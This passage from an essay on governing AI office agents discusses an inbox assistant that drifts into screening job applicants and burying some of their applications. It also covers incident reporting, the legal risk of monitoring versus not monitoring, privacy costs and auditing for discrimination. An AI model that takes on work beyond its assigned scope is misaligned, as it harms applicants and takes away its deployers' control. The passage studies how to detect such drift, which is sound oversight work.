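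Lastly, the deployer should record the incident, correct the list of assignments and decide whether the agent may do this work in future. If it may, the deployer has to treat it as a screening or triage system, with whatever legal duties that brings. If not, the deployer needs a technical limit to prevent it. Either way, the deployer should tell the provider, whose other customers have the same agent. Developers have begun to publish comparable reports about their models. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses incidents, and came with six reports. The framework is voluntary, and firms that sell office agents seem to have no similar practice.

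### Whether it is safer not to know

A cautious lawyer might advise the retailer not to monitor at all. A principal ratifies an act only if it knows the material facts or chooses not to find out, and a provider may be liable for a customer's conduct only if it had reason to know of it. Monitoring creates that knowledge and a dated written record of it, which an opponent in court can often demand. False alarms add to the risk, because if reviewers dismiss 10,940 alarms in bulk, one of those alarms may concern the customer who later sues.

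The lawyer is right that an alarm nobody reads is probably worse for the firm than no alarm. A firm shouldn't collect more alarms than its staff can examine, which is another reason to filter first. This is an argument for limiting monitoring, but it doesn't show that the firm is safer not monitoring at all.

Failing to check for these decisions gives a company little protection from liability, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have found out. Skipping an easy check may itself be negligent. Disparate-impact claims don't depend on what the employer knew. If an agent counts as high-risk under the AI Act, Nannini and colleagues' conclusion about untraceable drift implies that a provider who can't trace the drift is breaking the rules. The harm also grows until someone finds the problem. If the assistant buries 20 applications a week, a weekly check finds the problem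 after about 20 applications, while a complaint six months later finds it after about 520.

This reply is strong for a manager who could open a folder in five minutes. It's weaker for a small clinic that would have to pay for a session classifier, and weakest where the people harmed have no legal claim. A firm that ignores all applicants equally risks very little in court, so liability gives it hardly any reason to look. The AI Act does require providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and Bisconti and colleagues argue that this monitoring should cover whole sequences of actions, but the duty doesn't extend to an inbox assistant that nobody intended for hiring.

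Lawmakers could change the incentive by being lenient to firms that find and report drift themselves. Colorado takes a step in that direction by giving firms 60 days to fix a problem, but a firm that learned of the problem from the attorney general gets the same 60 days. A better rule would reserve leniency for firms that were looking for drift.

### The privacy cost

Reading an agent's sessions exposes other people's private information. The manager's mailbox contains CVs, a colleague's sick note and perhaps a message from the manager's divorce lawyer, and the clinic's sessions contain patients' symptoms. The applicants and patients wrote to a firm or a clinic, and probably didn't expect a software company to study what they wrote.

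Anthropic's method shows how protecting customers' privacy can make drift harder to detect. Its researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, and its software excluded any group of actions that came from too few customers. Those are good protections, but a new kind of drift starts in a handful of firms, so it would be among the first things left out of the results.

Filtering by access logs eases the conflict somewhat. In the example with a million sessions, the classifier then has to process the content of only 50,000, and people open 491 innocent sessions instead of 9,990. The deployer can also run the classifier on its own systems and send the provider only counts.

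To check for discrimination, the firm has to compare outcomes by characteristics such as sex and age, so it needs to know them for each applicant. The plaintiffs' expert in Mobley v. Workday couldn't analyse age because this information was missing. Guessing sex from first names is crude, and asking everyone for their race and date of birth gives an agent that may already be screening applicants more information to screen them by. It is safer to invite applicants to give these details on a separate form that the agent can't open. An outside auditor can then match the details to the outcomes and give the firm only the rates for each group.
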